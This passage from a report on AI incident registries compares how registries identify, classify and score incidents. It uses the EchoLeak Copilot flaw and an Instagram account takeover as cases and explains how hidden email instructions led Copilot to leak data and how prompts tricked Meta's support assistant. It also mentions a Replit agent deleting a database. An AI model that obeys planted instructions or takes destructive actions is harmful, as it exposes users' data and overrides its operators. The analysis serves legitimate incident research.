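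Capture-recapture also assumes that the registries are independent, meaning that an incident's presence in one doesn't change its chance of being in the other. AIID and AIM don't satisfy this assumption because both rely mainly on news, and Mengesha and colleagues think the two registries' sources probably overlap substantially. A widely reported fatal crash is likely to be in both registries, while a harm that no journalist covers is probably in neither. This makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, so the estimate is too low.

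Suppose 12,000 incidents happened but journalists covered only 6,000. If the two registries picked 1,000 and 3,000 incidents independently from the news, they would share about 500, and the formula would again give 6,000. The estimate would be the same if 100,000 incidents had happened and journalists had still covered 6,000, because incidents without coverage could not enter either registry.

Missed matches raise the estimate and shared sources lower it, but there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Kumar and colleagues likewise warn that duplicates among their sources can't be used to infer how many events nobody disclosed or found, since the sources overlap and aren't a random sample. It would be better to compare a news-based registry with a list compiled in a different way, such as crash reports that manufacturers must file with a regulator, but both lists would have to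 cover the same kind of incident.

### One Copilot flaw across five registries

The Microsoft 365 Copilot email flaw of June 2025 has the identifier CVE-2025-32711. The Aim Labs researchers who found it called it EchoLeak. BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) explains the attack. An attacker would send an email that looked like an ordinary business document but contained hidden instructions. If the user later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot would retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put confidential data into the address of a link or image. The browser could then request the image automatically, sending the data to the attacker.

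The CVE record names the product and classifies the weakness as a form of injection. Microsoft assigned the number and published the record on 11 June 2025. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the record along with data from the NVD, which scores the flaw differently from Microsoft. The record links to Microsoft's security advisory and Aim's account, but not to any AI registry. The name "EchoLeak" appears only in the web address of Aim's page, so searching the title and description for it would find nothing.

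AIID holds the BleepingComputer article as report 5307 and Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025) as report 5329. Both articles include the CVE number. But the only numbered incident in AIID's listing for the product is the audit-log flaw, so AIID seems to hold EchoLeak as reports without an incident. This fits its rules, because Microsoft said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak in the real world.

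EchoLeak is record AIR-2025-0039 in the Agent Incident Registry. Kumar and colleagues classify it as a demonstration, not as real harm. They note that the research paper they cite for the flaw has "real-world exploit" in its title, which could mislead anyone who classified the record by title alone.

| Registry | Record of EchoLeak | What the record represents | Links to other registries |
|---|---|---|---|
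| CVE | CVE-2025-32711 | A vulnerability in a Microsoft product | None to an AI registry |
| MITRE ATLAS | Prompt injection in general; unclear whether a case study covers EchoLeak | A method of attack | Unclear |
| AIID | Reports 5307 and 5329, apparently without an incident | News about a flaw | The CVE number, in the text of the articles |
| OECD AIM | Unclear | It would be a hazard under the OECD's definition | Unclear |
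| Agent Incident Registry | AIR-2025-0039 | A demonstrated attack without known harm | Optional fields for CVE and ATLAS |

The CVE number could connect most of these records if every registry had a field for it. Kumar and colleagues include an optional field, and they don't treat a blank as evidence that no CVE record exists. AIM gives the number in the summary of at least one later entry, the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), where a program could find it by searching the text.

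Dates are less useful for matching records of this flaw, because a registry could reasonably choose any of four. Aim Labs devised the attack in January 2025, Microsoft reserved the CVE number in April and fixed the flaw in May, and the public learned of it in June.

Some flaws have no CVE number. According to the AI Incident Database (AIID), Microsoft reportedly chose not to assign one to an audit-log flaw. CVE also doesn't cover harms unrelated to security. McGregor and colleagues were planning a common incident identifier for multiple databases in 2022, but AIID and the Agent Incident Registry still number their records separately.

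### Naming the AI system

Researchers could match records more easily if registries named AI systems consistently. There is no standard way to name a model, its version and the way someone accessed it, such as through a chat website, a programming interface, a downloaded copy or a product built on the model.

Even product names vary. AIM's summaries refer to "Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise" and "Copilot for M365", while the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) covers both "365 Copilot" and "Microsoft Copilot Personal". A program that required identical names could miss a match, but ignoring the differences could lead it to confuse separate products.

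Security databases use a standard format for product names called Common Platform Enumeration. Both entries for the EchoLeak vulnerability list Microsoft as the vendor and 365 Copilot as the product, but their version fields differ. Microsoft's entry has an asterisk, meaning any version, while the National Vulnerability Database's has a hyphen, meaning that versions don't apply. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers and fixed the flaw there, so customers had no update to install. Copilot uses OpenAI's GPT models, but neither entry lists which model it was using.

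The access route matters because EchoLeak depended on Copilot's ability to read a user's email. The same model on a chat website without mailbox access could not have leaked those messages, so a record that named only the model would leave out a necessary part of the cause. But if a record named only Copilot, researchers could not use it to look for similar weaknesses in other products built on that model.

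The version can matter just as much. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to estimate how often ChatGPT's default model gave undesirable responses in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Under several simplifying assumptions, the rate was about 60 per cent up to July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October to December. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and updated it in October, so even "GPT-5" refers to more than one system. A registry that records only "ChatGPT" would group models that may behave very differently.

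Paeth and colleagues point out that public reports rarely reveal a system's exact model or configuration, and that customers can modify some systems themselves. This makes it harder for editors to identify variants in AIID, since a variant has to involve the same system as an earlier incident.

Vague names also affect counts by company. Allmendinger and colleagues recorded separately who deployed a system, who provided it and who supplied the component that failed. Their main results left out component suppliers, such as a company whose general-purpose model runs inside another company's product. Including these suppliers would have added 53 incidents to the 1,901 they compared with company filings, without changing the paper's main findings. But a registry that listed only the product's maker would show a lower count for a supplier like OpenAI.

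Registries could put the model, version, product and access route in separate fields and mark any that are unknown, as the Agent Incident Registry does for details that its sources don't establish. For systems that a company updates on its own servers, the date of the event may be the best clue to the version. AIM's date often doesn't help identify the version, because it is the date of the news report.

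## How harms, causes and attack techniques are classified

Registries label their records so that people can search, sort and count them. The labels come from taxonomies that different groups built for different purposes. Some describe the harm, while others describe the cause, the flaw in the system or the attacker's method. A record can carry one label of each kind without contradiction. Interoperability problems arise when two registries describe the same thing, such as the harm, with categories that don't match.

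### What harm occurred

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) developed the AI Harm Framework, which annotators have used to label incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID). They first decide whether there was AI harm. According to the AIID's *CSETv1 Charts*, AI harm requires that an entity experienced a harmful event or issue directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. Annotators then separate tangible harm (observable injury, loss or damage) from intangible harm, such as a violation of someone's rights. They also mark whether the harm has occurred or might still occur.

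The annotators found differential treatment by race in 43 AIID incidents, but only 37 of these met CSET's definition of AI harm. Anyone who quotes a count of racial discrimination from these labels therefore needs to state whether it includes all 43 incidents or only the 37.

AIAAIC's harm taxonomy has nine main categories and 69 subcategories, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026). The OECD's definition of an incident lists four much broader groups of harm, one of which combines harm to property, communities and the environment.

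The MIT AI Risk Repository's domain taxonomy started as a way to organise risks that researchers had written about. It has seven domains:

1. discrimination and toxicity
2. privacy and security
3. misinformation
4. malicious actors and misuse
5. human-computer interaction
6. socioeconomic and environmental harms
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

The domains contain 24 subdomains. Subdomain 4.3, for instance, covers fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

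This taxonomy describes types of risk, as Mylius (2025) points out in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, although Sidhu and colleagues group it with those that classify harm. It has no category for death, financial loss or property damage, so Mylius added ten types of harm based on CSET's framework when he used a language model to label AIID's incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now uses 13. Without these labels, a fatal car crash and a harmless malfunction could both appear only as "lack of capability or robustness".

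The number of MIT subdomains varies by source. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* gives 23, Allmendinger and colleagues used 24, and *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from the news, has 25. A researcher who combines these datasets needs to know which version each one uses.

### Why it occurred

AIID also hosts the Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy for technical analysis. Annotators record the system's goal (such as face recognition), the technology it used, and the technical fault that made it fail (such as insufficient training data). News articles seldom establish the fault, so annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" and can attach the text that supports it.

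MIT's simpler causal taxonomy has three fields, which record whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the cause was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. For the Replit agent that deleted a database, the labels would probably be AI, unintentional and post-deployment. An engineer could not find the fault from these labels, but they are much easier to apply than GMF's.

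The timing field does little to distinguish incidents from one another. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that only 2 per cent of AIID's incidents had a pre-deployment cause, whereas about half had an intentional cause. The pre-deployment share is probably low because the taxonomy was designed for risks, many of which concern systems still in development, while people usually notice harm only once a system is in use.

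The causal taxonomy also has more than one version. AIID's version includes an "other" option in all three fields, which makes 27 possible combinations. *RiskNet* drops that option and has eight combinations, none of which fits a record that AIID labels "other".

### What kind of flaw, and how an attacker acted

AVID sorts flaws into security, ethics and performance, and separately labels the stage of development, from understanding the business need to deployment. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce AVID's labels for the model that rated a neutral sentence about a film differently depending on the country. AVID classifies this flaw as an ethics problem, under group fairness, at the deployment stage.

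The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) assigns numbers to types of weakness, whereas CVE assigns them to individual flaws. Kumar and colleagues copied this separation in the Agent Incident Registry. Each record has a permanent number that doesn't depend on its labels, so curators can reclassify a record without breaking references to it.

MITRE ATLAS classifies attacks by tactic, which is the attacker's goal, and by technique, which is how the attacker tries to achieve it. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 16 tactics and 84 techniques in the version of November 2025, up from 15 and 66 a month earlier. Because the categories can change this quickly, an analyst might have labelled the same attack with a different technique in November than in October.

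The OWASP lists rank broad categories of risk so that companies know what to work on. For applications built on large language models, OWASP based three quarters of the ranking on a survey of about 29 practitioners and one quarter on incident data (Lambros and Wilson, 2026, *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*). The two sources agreed only weakly. A high rank therefore mostly reflects expert judgement and is a poor guide to how often that kind of incident occurs.

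### One incident under every taxonomy

In April 2026 hackers took over Instagram accounts by using ordinary text prompts to get Meta's AI support assistant to link the accounts to new email addresses. They defaced some accounts with pro-Iranian messages and listed others for sale. The stolen accounts included those of everyday users, the retailer Sephora and the Obama White House.

Allmendinger and colleagues assigned this incident to MIT subdomain 2.2 and recorded economic and reputational harm. The other labels below are based on each taxonomy's wording, and another annotator could reasonably choose differently.

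| Taxonomy | What it describes | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Harm | Harm that occurred; tangible if losing an account counts as a loss |
| AIAAIC | Harm | Financial and reputational harm |
| OECD | Harm | Harm to property; possibly a violation of rights |
| MIT domains | Risk | Privacy and security; 2.2, AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| GMF | Technical cause | Goal: customer support (known); fault: "potential" unless Meta confirms it |
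| MIT causal | General cause | Human, intentional, post-deployment |
| AVID | Flaw | Security, at the deployment stage |
| CWE | Software weakness | Weak password recovery mechanism (CWE-640) |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack technique | Prompt injection |
| OWASP list for language models | Category of risk | Prompt injection, or excessive agency |

Most of these labels are compatible because they describe different aspects of the incident. A researcher could use the table to study what harm tends to follow prompt injection, which they could not do with any single taxonomy.

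Some choices are still awkward. The hackers deceived the assistant to gain control of other people's property, so an annotator might prefer MIT's fraud subdomain, 4.3, to 2.2, which would move the incident to another domain. For OWASP, the annotator has to decide whether the main problem was the hackers' prompt or the assistant's power to change an account's email address.

### What a crosswalk loses

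A crosswalk can convert labels automatically only if each category in one taxonomy fits inside a single category in the other. Suppose one registry has 60 records under "privacy and security", and another has separate categories for privacy and for security. The crosswalk shows that each record belongs in one of the two categories, but not which one. Until someone relabels the records, the number that belong under privacy could be anything from 0 to 60.

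Uncertainty about how to classify records also makes totals and trends uncertain. If 40 records in one year clearly concern privacy and another 60 might, the total for privacy is between 40 and 100. If the next year brings 50 clear cases and 60 ambiguous ones, the total is between 50 and 110. Privacy incidents might then have risen by as many as 70 or fallen by as many as 50.

Relabelling the 60 records is better than splitting them evenly, which would be a guess. If there are too many to relabel, a random sample is enough for an estimate. With 6,000 ambiguous records, correctly relabelling a random 400 would usually give the split to within about five percentage points. If the second registry allows several labels per record, all 60 could belong in both categories, and the two counts could total as many as 120.

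Merging categories is easier because their counts can be added exactly, but it loses detail. In an older snapshot of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, 329 of the 426 incidents in the domain of malicious actors and misuse were in the fraud subdomain. Someone who received only the domain labels could not tell that three quarters of these incidents involved fraud or manipulation rather than, for example, cyberattacks.

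Some categories in one taxonomy have no counterpart in another. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classifies how companies, courts and others responded to incidents in AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. It starts from an MIT taxonomy of 23 ways to reduce risk and adds nine kinds of response found in news articles. One of these, denial, is applied 288 times. The MIT taxonomy has no category for denial because denying responsibility doesn't reduce a risk, so converting the labels back to that taxonomy would delete all 288.

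Matching categories by name can also go wrong. MIT puts privacy and security in the same domain. AVID's matrix has a privacy heading within performance, which covers techniques such as anonymisation and encryption. A crosswalk that paired AVID's security domain with MIT's "privacy and security" would therefore miss AVID's privacy records.

A single organisation can create the same problem when it revises its own categories. In April 2026, MITRE split the tactic "Defense Evasion" in ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks, into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). It also published guidance on the change and a machine-readable list of changes. An analyst who recorded the specific technique behind an attack can usually look up its new tactic, but one who recorded only "Defense Evasion" has to go back to the evidence. Registries can limit this problem by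 storing the most detailed label they have and deriving the broader ones from it.

### How coarse categories can change a finding

Allmendinger and colleagues measured how much the level of detail mattered in their study of whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems go on to cause. For each of 1,901 incidents, they checked whether the company's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission mentioned that type of risk, either before the incident or in the next regular filing. If not, they counted the incident as undisclosed.

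The researchers focused particularly on what they call social system harms, which damage the information people rely on, democratic processes or the distribution of power. They compared these with system failures, where an AI system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack, and then repeated the analysis with broader categories.

| Level at which incidents and filings had to match | All incidents undisclosed | Social system harms undisclosed | System failures undisclosed |
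|---|---|---|---|
| The same one of 24 subdomains | 50% | 98% | 33% |
| The same one of 7 domains | 42% | 58% | 33% |
| Any AI harm at all | 26% | 33% | 20% |

The change from 24 subdomains to 7 domains reduced the undisclosed share of social system harms by 40 percentage points. About 67 of the 169 such incidents therefore went from undisclosed to disclosed, although the filings were the same.

Matching disclosures by broad domain credited companies with disclosing social system harms they had not mentioned, because each domain combines such a harm with risks that companies do mention. The misinformation domain, for example, covers both false statements by chatbots and damage to the wider information ecosystem. A company that warned only that its chatbot might be inaccurate was therefore also credited with disclosing harm to the press or to public debate. The broader match barely changed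 the results for system failures because companies already tended to disclose them under the narrower categories.

The main finding holds, since companies left social system harms undisclosed more often than system failures at every level. But the gap shrinks from 65 percentage points to 25. A shared taxonomy with only the seven domains would have hidden most of the difference.

More detailed categories aren't always more useful, though. Allmendinger and colleagues considered matching incidents to company filings using the 1,725 individual risks behind the MIT taxonomy, but the filings are too vague for that. They used the taxonomy's subdomains instead, some of which were too broad. Two coders checked 94 incidents that the study had counted as disclosed, and each found that the filing described the harm in 89 of them. The clear mismatches came from subdomains that cover quite different problems,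 such as one that includes both crashes involving Tesla's cars and the poor performance of its factory robots.

### How much of AIID has labels

A taxonomy is useful for counting only if someone has applied it to enough records. McGregor (2021), in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, reported that CSET had applied the first edition of its taxonomy to every incident then in AIID. Human annotators have not kept up since. By 2024, AIID held more than 750 incidents, and Paeth and colleagues found that 214 had been classified with CSET's second edition and 188 with GMF.

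Relating harms to technical causes requires incidents with both sets of labels. The totals don't show how many incidents had both, but the number could have been anywhere from zero to 188. The labelled incidents might also differ from the rest, so their proportions may not apply to the whole database.

Language models have applied the MIT taxonomies to many of the incidents that lacked labels. Mylius processed the full database this way in 2025, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative says its tracker now covers all of AIID's incidents. However, Sidhu and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that none of the taxonomies AIID hosted covered the full database. Both statements may be true, because the labels on AIID's own site can lag behind those on the tracker.

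Coverage therefore varies widely among the taxonomies. A model assigned the MIT labels, usually without human review, and they cover nearly all incidents. People assigned the CSET and GMF labels, which cover a minority of incidents. For CSET, two annotators independently classified each labeled incident.

### How well people and models agree

A common taxonomy won't make two people's counts comparable if they label the same record differently. To test this, Popchanovska and colleagues had two annotators label 300 records of responses to incidents, choosing up to five of 32 categories for each record. Neither annotator saw the other's labels or those of the language model, GPT-5-mini.

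The researchers measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two annotators share by the number of distinct labels they used between them. If one chooses "investigation" and "lawsuit", and the other chooses those two plus "compensation", they share two labels out of three and score 0.67. The two annotators scored 0.66 overall and chose identical sets of labels for only 81 records, or 27 per cent.

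Agreement was higher between the model and each annotator (0.76 and 0.81) than between the two annotators. Mengesha and colleagues found the same pattern when people and a model judged whether AIID incidents matched a particular question. The table gives Cohen's kappa, with Allmendinger and colleagues' score for comparison.

| Study | What they labelled | Agreement between people | Agreement between model and people |
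|---|---|---|---|
| Popchanovska and colleagues | Responses to incidents | 0.76 | 0.84 and 0.88 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Whether an incident involved injury by an autonomous vehicle | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Whether an incident matched a question about AI chatbots | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Risk type, victim, company and other labels | Not reported | 0.92 |

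These results suggest that models can label incidents about as consistently as people can, but they don't show that the labels are right, because a model and a person may mislabel an incident in the same way. In Popchanovska and colleagues' test, the annotators also worked from lists of actions that GPT-5-mini had extracted from the articles, so they could not notice an action that the model had left out. Mengesha and colleagues had only a handful of raters and describe their comparison as a sanity check.

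Average agreement scores also hide low agreement on individual categories. The two annotators in Popchanovska and colleagues' study had a kappa of 0.17 for "conflict of interest protections", so a count of that category would depend heavily on who did the labelling. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's pilot with ten incidents, assigning the EU AI Act's risk levels was the hardest task for the models. Before the team rewrote the instructions, four of the eight models agreed with the human consensus less often than chance would predict. Agreement improved after the rewrite, but this is weak evidence that the new instructions work better, because the team developed and tested them on the same ten incidents.

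Lambros and Wilson give the clearest evidence of why some categories fail. They used three language models to sort 6,639 records from CVE, two other vulnerability databases and AIAAIC into 20 categories that OWASP was considering. Human reviewers checked the security records and found that 93 per cent of those labelled as prompt injection belonged in that category, compared with only 13 per cent of those labelled as weaknesses in "vectors and embeddings" (the numerical representations that AI systems use to search text). The models often confused this category with data poisoning.

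Labels were also unreliable in the category for attacks that expose a system's hidden instructions, where 31 per cent were correct. The models tended to confuse these attacks with prompt injection. Many real attacks involve both, because an attacker may first extract the hidden instructions to write a better injection. If such an attack can have only one label, the count for each category depends on an arbitrary choice. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's pilot also required one label per taxonomy, and the team suggests scoring how relevant each category is instead.

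The human checks covered none of the 342 AIAAIC records. When the models labelled a separate set of 46 incidents involving AI agents, they reproduced 26 per cent of the labels that OWASP's curators had assigned. The set is small, but the result suggests that a labelling method may not work equally well on another registry's records.

### Several taxonomies or one common core

McGregor, who founded AIID, argued in 2021 that the database should not offer "one canonical source of truth", because reasonable people have good grounds for classifying the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues defend using several taxonomies, arguing that each can describe a different aspect of an incident.

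The people who use these labels also have different needs. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that security specialists and people working on general safety have different priorities and methods, and that forcing either group to follow the other's norms slows adoption. In the Instagram case, a security team would want to know about the password recovery weakness, while a consumer agency would care more about what the victims lost.

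These are good reasons to label harms, causes, flaws and techniques separately, but they give weaker support for CSET, AIAAIC and the OECD each categorizing harm differently. Someone who wants to know how many incidents caused financial loss has to reconcile three sets of categories for little benefit.

Registries don't need several taxonomies to represent disagreement between reasonable people. Popchanovska and colleagues' annotators disagreed while using the same categories and instructions. A registry could publish both annotators' labels under a single taxonomy, which would preserve the disagreement and make it possible to measure.

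Supporters of a common core want every registry to use the same limited set of categories, along with any labels of its own. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities could adopt a taxonomy built from incident records as a shared vocabulary. Such a taxonomy would be better suited to classifying harm than MIT's domains, because its categories would come from actual incidents.

It is difficult to choose how detailed the categories should be. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether anyone can design categories that cover every incident without overlapping and are still specific enough to be informative. Seven domains were too few to keep social system harms distinct in Allmendinger and colleagues' study, while some of OWASP's narrower categories were too hard to tell apart. Taxonomies also become outdated as technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues note that a taxonomy of AI methods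 from before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Updating it would make new records harder to compare with old ones.

Registries could make their taxonomies easier to convert even if they don't agree on categories. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) asks that new taxonomies be machine-readable, give each category a unique identifier, and ideally map onto other major taxonomies. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* found that researchers had mostly published AI risk taxonomies as papers rather than as linked data that software can use. It singles out AVID's taxonomy for having a machine-readable schema.

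Mylius instead suggests having a language model relabel old records under whatever taxonomy a researcher needs. Allmendinger and colleagues did this for three registries, and so did Popchanovska and colleagues, without waiting for the registries to agree. Relabeling avoids the ambiguity of a crosswalk because the model reads the original report instead of converting a label. It also makes a common core less urgent for researchers, although a government office that wants a quick count would still benefit from one.

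Two teams that relabel the same records with different models or instructions may get different counts, so they need to publish their instructions and check samples by hand. Relabelling works better for harms than for technical causes, because a model working from a news article can't recover details that the company never released.

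## How severity is scored

Many databases add a severity rating because a label for the kind of harm doesn't indicate how bad it was. But "severity" can mean three different things: how much damage a flaw could do if someone exploited it, how much harm an event actually did, or how urgently someone needs to act. These can differ widely, as they do for the Microsoft 365 Copilot email flaw, which several registries record.

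| Meaning of severity | How people measure it | The Copilot flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Possible damage | Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), 0 to 10 | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) |
| Actual harm | Incident ratings, such as those in the MIT AI Incident Tracker | None known |
| Urgency | Evidence of exploitation, forecasts, and whether a fix exists | No known exploitation, and nothing for customers to install |

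The record that GCVE reproduces includes two kinds of data on urgency. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted no known exploitation of the flaw, but said that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact was total. The record also includes an EPSS score, a statistical forecast of the chance that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026 the score was 7.2 per cent, higher than for about 94 per cent of vulnerabilities, even though Microsoft had fixed the flaw 18 months earlier.

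Even one company can rate the same flaw differently on two scales. STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) lists another Copilot flaw with a CVSS score of 7.5, which counts as "High", and a Microsoft severity rating of "Critical". A registry that copied only the word would record the flaw as "High" or "Critical" depending on which scale its editors used.

### Calculating the Copilot flaw's score

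FIRST, a non-profit association of security response teams, maintains CVSS. Analysts using version 3.1 choose values for eight inputs. Four describe how easy the flaw is to exploit, and three describe the loss of confidentiality, integrity (whether data stays unaltered) and availability. The eighth input, scope, is "changed" if the attack affects something outside the vulnerable component's security boundary.

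Microsoft and NVD agree on six of the eight inputs for the Copilot flaw. The numerical values come from *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022).

| Input | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network: 0.85 | Network: 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low: 0.77 | Low: 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None: 0.85 | None: 0.85 |
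| User interaction (UI) | None: 0.85 | None: 0.85 |
| Scope | **Changed** | **Unchanged** |
| Confidentiality loss (C) | High: 0.56 | High: 0.56 |
| Integrity loss (I) | **Low: 0.22** | **None: 0** |
| Availability loss (A) | None: 0 | None: 0 |

NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* sets out the calculation:

1. Combined loss = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
2. Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
3. Impact, if scope is unchanged = 6.42 × combined loss
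4. Impact, if scope is changed = 7.52 × (combined loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (combined loss − 0.02)¹⁵
5. Base score = impact + exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if scope is changed

Analysts cap the result at 10 and round it up to one decimal place. If the impact is zero or less, the score is 0.

Exploitability is the same for both organisations:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

With Microsoft's inputs, the rest of the calculation is:

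- Combined loss = 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 × 1 = 0.6568
- Impact = 7.52 × 0.6278 − 3.25 × 0.6368¹⁵ = 4.717
- Base score = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3

With NVD's inputs, it is:

- Combined loss = 1 − 0.44 × 1 × 1 = 0.56
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595
- Base score = 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5

Scope accounts for more of the gap than integrity. Changing only the scope in NVD's version would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6, while changing only integrity would raise it to 8.2. "Critical" scores start at 9.0, so Microsoft's rating depends on both choices.

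The record doesn't explain why NVD chose different values. For a different flaw, NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025) shows that its analysts replaced a submitter's "changed" scope with "unchanged" because it was unclear whether a scope change had occurred. The same doubt could apply to Copilot because people can reasonably disagree about whether the assistant and the emails it reads are within the same security boundary.

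Researchers can trace this disagreement only because both organisations published the inputs to their scores. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* requires anyone who publishes a score to include these inputs in a line of text called a vector. An AI registry that stored only "9.3" would lose the inputs that explain the score.

### Where the numbers come from

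The formula's odd constants and fifteenth power have no published rationale. According to Mell and colleagues, CVSS's maintainers first sorted a set of real vulnerabilities into five levels, from low to critical. They then hired mathematicians to find an equation whose scores would fall within a target range for each level. No equation fitted perfectly, so the specification allows a deviation of up to 0.5 points.

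Mell and colleagues tested the result by having 12 of the maintainers' experts compare pairs of vectors and judge which was more severe. The 66 vectors in the test covered 90 per cent of the vulnerabilities in NVD. The researchers combined the experts' judgements by a voting method, then looked for the set of scores closest to the CVSS scores that was fully consistent with the combined judgements. The CVSS scores differed from that set by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most.

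The 1.8-point gap between Microsoft and NVD is more than four times that maximum, so the choice of inputs can introduce much more error than the equation does. The test also shows only that the equation matches its maintainers' opinions, not that flaws with higher scores cause more harm.

CVSS v4.0 dropped the single equation. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), experts ranked 270 groups of vectors, with each group made up of vectors they considered about equally severe. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4* explains that six features of a vector determine its group, and that the score now comes from a lookup table.

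The new version also replaced scope with separate ratings for the loss to the vulnerable system and to any "subsequent" systems, as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* describes. For Copilot, analysts would no longer have to make one yes-or-no choice that changes the whole calculation, but they would still have to decide where one system ends and another begins.

User interaction now has three values: none, passive and active. These might suit the Copilot attack better, because it needed the user to ask a related question but not to click on anything. Both organisations chose "none" under version 3.1. If Microsoft had counted the question as required interaction, its score would have been 8.2.

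### What CVSS leaves out for AI

An attack on an AI system may work only some of the time, because the same prompt can produce different answers. CVSS 3.1 rates attack complexity as "low" if an attacker can expect repeatable success and "high" if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. An attack that works one time in five doesn't clearly fit either value. If each attempt were independent, though, an attacker who tried ten times would have an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

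Changing the Copilot flaw's attack complexity from low to high would reduce Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 7.5. A measured success rate, reported with the number of attempts allowed, would be much more informative than either label.

CVSS scores also largely leave out harm to people. They measure an attack's effects on software, hardware and networks. FIRST's specification excludes the number of customers affected, the money lost and any threat to life. If an attacker made a medical chatbot recommend a dangerous dose, an analyst could score the altered answer as a loss of integrity, but a patient's death would not raise the score.

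CVSS 4.0 has supplemental ratings for safety, recovery and provider urgency, among others, according to Debian's documentation for a CVSS software library. FIRST's guide states that these ratings don't change the final score. An analyst can therefore record a danger to people, but someone who sorts flaws by score alone will miss it.

CVSS scores can fail to reflect bias at all. AVID's record of the biased sentiment model, for instance, describes no obvious loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Without a loss in any of these, the CVSS formula gives 0, which the scale labels "None". In a merged database, this would look like a finding that the bias was harmless, so the field should be left blank.

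These omissions are reasonable for a system designed to compare software flaws. INCIBE's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* stresses that CVSS measures severity, not risk, and that organisations also need to consider their own circumstances. The omissions become a problem when an AI registry treats the score as a general measure of harm.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with a CVSS base score and adds ratings for features of AI agents, such as autonomy, tool use and unpredictability. This covers some of what CVSS omits, particularly when an agent can turn a small flaw into a large one. But any disagreement about the CVSS score carries over into the AIVSS score.

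*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow et al., 2025) proposes a broader score for 29 groups of AI failures, developed from more than 1,200 incidents in AIID. It multiplies likelihood by impact, applies a function that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and then adjusts the result for context, governance, technical exposure, place of deployment and any risk that remains after safeguards.

Combining harm, likelihood and governance into one severity score can help a company set priorities, but it makes scores harder to compare across registries. Two events that injured the same number of people could receive different scores because one company had better governance. Likelihood is also difficult to estimate from AIID, since a failure may appear often in the database because journalists often cover it. Readers could recover the harm rating only if the registry published each rating separately.

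### Severity scales for incidents

The MIT AI Incident Tracker has the most detailed severity ratings of the event registries. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, describe its data from 10 June 2026, when it covered 1,498 incidents. Each incident had a rating from 0 to 5 for ten types of harm:

- physical
- infrastructure
- property
- financial
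- environmental
- malicious content
- differential treatment
- civil rights
- democracy
- privacy

Each type of harm has three ratings. The direct rating covers harm that the incident caused immediately, and the indirect rating covers secondary harm. For example, a robotaxi crash might directly injure a pedestrian and indirectly reduce the family's income. The inferred rating covers harm that the description of the incident suggests. With ten types of harm, each incident has 30 severity ratings, for a total of 44,940.

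Most of these ratings are low. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and only 10 have a rating of 5. Separate columns preserve distinctions that a single score would hide, but adding up the ratings could count the same loss more than once, for instance if a model rated it as both direct and inferred.

AIM separates incidents from hazards by whether harm has occurred, but this doesn't show how much harm occurred, because a modest financial loss and a death can both be incidents. The OECD's *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* discusses the severity of harm separately from its type, and that distinction would be a better starting point for a scale.

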